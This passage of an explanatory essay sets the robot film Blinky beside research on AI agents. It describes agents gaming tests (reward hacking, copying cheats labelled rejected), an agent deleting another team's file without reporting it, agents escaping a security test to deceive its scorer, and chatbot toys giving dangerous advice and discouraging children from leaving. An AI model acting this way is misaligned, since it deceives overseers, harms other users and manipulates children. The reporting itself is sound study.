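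Gemini's scores also need some care because it was judging written answers, which is easier than running a household. Without a constitution, it had to decide whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old. Still, its ordinary judgement was clearly better than Blinky's. But the last column shows that the rules with the best ordinary score did badly once somebody told the model to reverse its values, so anyone who could change a robot's basic instructions might undo much of its good behaviour.

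The 51 questions behind these scores come from *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, the play *R.U.R.*, Asimov's story "Runaround" and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Blinky™* may be among the 824 works, but nobody judged its robot's decisions for the comparison. One of the generated rules would have suited the Nevilles' robot. Under that rule, a machine asks people for guidance when its instructions conflict, whereas Blinky crashes when this happens.

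### Harm in plain words

An earlier study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), tested four chatbots on orders that somebody might give a robot at home or at work. The chatbots were available in December 2023, so the models are now about three years old. The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, and asked it to rate whether each task on a list was acceptable and how difficult it was. The list included 31 harmful tasks, as well as ordinary ones such as making coffee and washing dishes.

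All four chatbots accepted at least one harmful task. HuggingChat, running Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten; ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, accepted eight; Google's Gemini accepted three; and Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-4, accepted one. Azeem and colleagues considered a single failure enough to call a system unsafe, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in its first few tests. The exact ranking means little because the researchers ran each prompt only once under each set of instructions and no robot carried anything out.

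The chatbots rejected a harm much more reliably when the prompt named it than when the prompt described it in plain steps. For example, "collect credit cards" sounds like an errand, even when it describes an act that is obviously wrong when called "physical theft". All four accepted a task that involved moving people's mobility aids into a corner, though the prompt didn't mention the owners' permission and some owners would have been unable to move without them.

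Alex's orders are therefore easy to catch, because he says "kill". His mother's threat is a little harder, because cleaning, cooking and dinner are all normal jobs for a household robot, and only the word "him" makes them murder. Current models would very probably notice, but a robot could still miss a harmful order that didn't sound violent.

Whether a task is harmful can also depend on context. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes someone a photograph and tells them everything will be safe if they hand over $200. This could easily be blackmail in an office, but in an art gallery it might be a sale. The researchers also found that when the chatbots had to rate whether a task was acceptable as well as how difficult it was, their errors fell from roughly a fifth of the tasks to an eighth.

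### Cheating on the task

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, if a programmer uses tests to check whether an AI agent has fixed some software, the agent could write code that recognises those tests and gives the expected answers without fixing the software.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the margin of error is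 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models may be due to chance, though the difference between the best and the worst is much too large to be. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

One of Gray Swan's examples could almost be a scene from *Blinky™*. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where several teams of programmers keep reusable files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did free up space, but a careful person would have checked whose file it was.

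That agent may have failed to think about the other team. In other cases, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Someone who blames literal obedience could say that these agents did what the instructions asked.

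But agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too. Seeing a teammate's work can hardly have made them worse at understanding the task. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which a machine that took the label literally would not have done.

Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar in its own tests. Five leading models took out-of-bounds shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs and, when asked afterwards, called the shortcuts wrong less than half the time (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

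This kind of cheating resembles malicious compliance in that the agents often seem to know what people wanted, but it doesn't require a grudge. Developers train many models by rewarding good results, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing the work. The habit can also lead to worse behaviour that is hard to describe as too much obedience. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

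Users may notice overeagerness more often than reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. One report can belong to several categories, and nobody has verified the incidents. The figure for reward hacking is probably too low, because users can't report a cheat that fooled them.

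Overeagerness presumably means doing more than the user asked. The film comes closer to real life here, since Blinky treats Mrs. Neville's remark to her son as a task to carry out.

### Toys that talk

The real products closest to Blinky are toys with chatbots inside. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four of them in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The four were a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two small robots. Companies market them to children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

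The teddy bear, Kumma, did worst. It told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Combs (2025) reported that it also explained how to light a match, and sometimes discussed sexually explicit subjects for more than ten minutes. PIRG found that companies had added protections for children, but that these "vary in effectiveness" and sometimes broke down completely (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

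Kumma answered questions and continued conversations that it should have stopped, but it didn't mistake a joke for an order, and it can't pick up a knife. PIRG also wrote that one toy raised sexual ideas the testers had not mentioned, so the problem wasn't only that the toys did what they were asked. The testers were adults looking for faults, so their results don't show how often a child would hear such things.

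The film is more accurate about Blinky's friendship with Alex. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Blinky is just as persistent, which annoys Alex, but a younger or lonelier child might find it hard to walk away.

The response to PIRG's findings was fairly quick and achieved much more than the recall in *Blinky™*. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to MPR News' *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a while, did an internal safety audit and made changes. By December 2025 Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

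PIRG's president, Faye Park, still asked supporters to urge the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to set stronger rules for AI toys, partly because of the data they collect about children. Parents might well have the same worry about Blinky.
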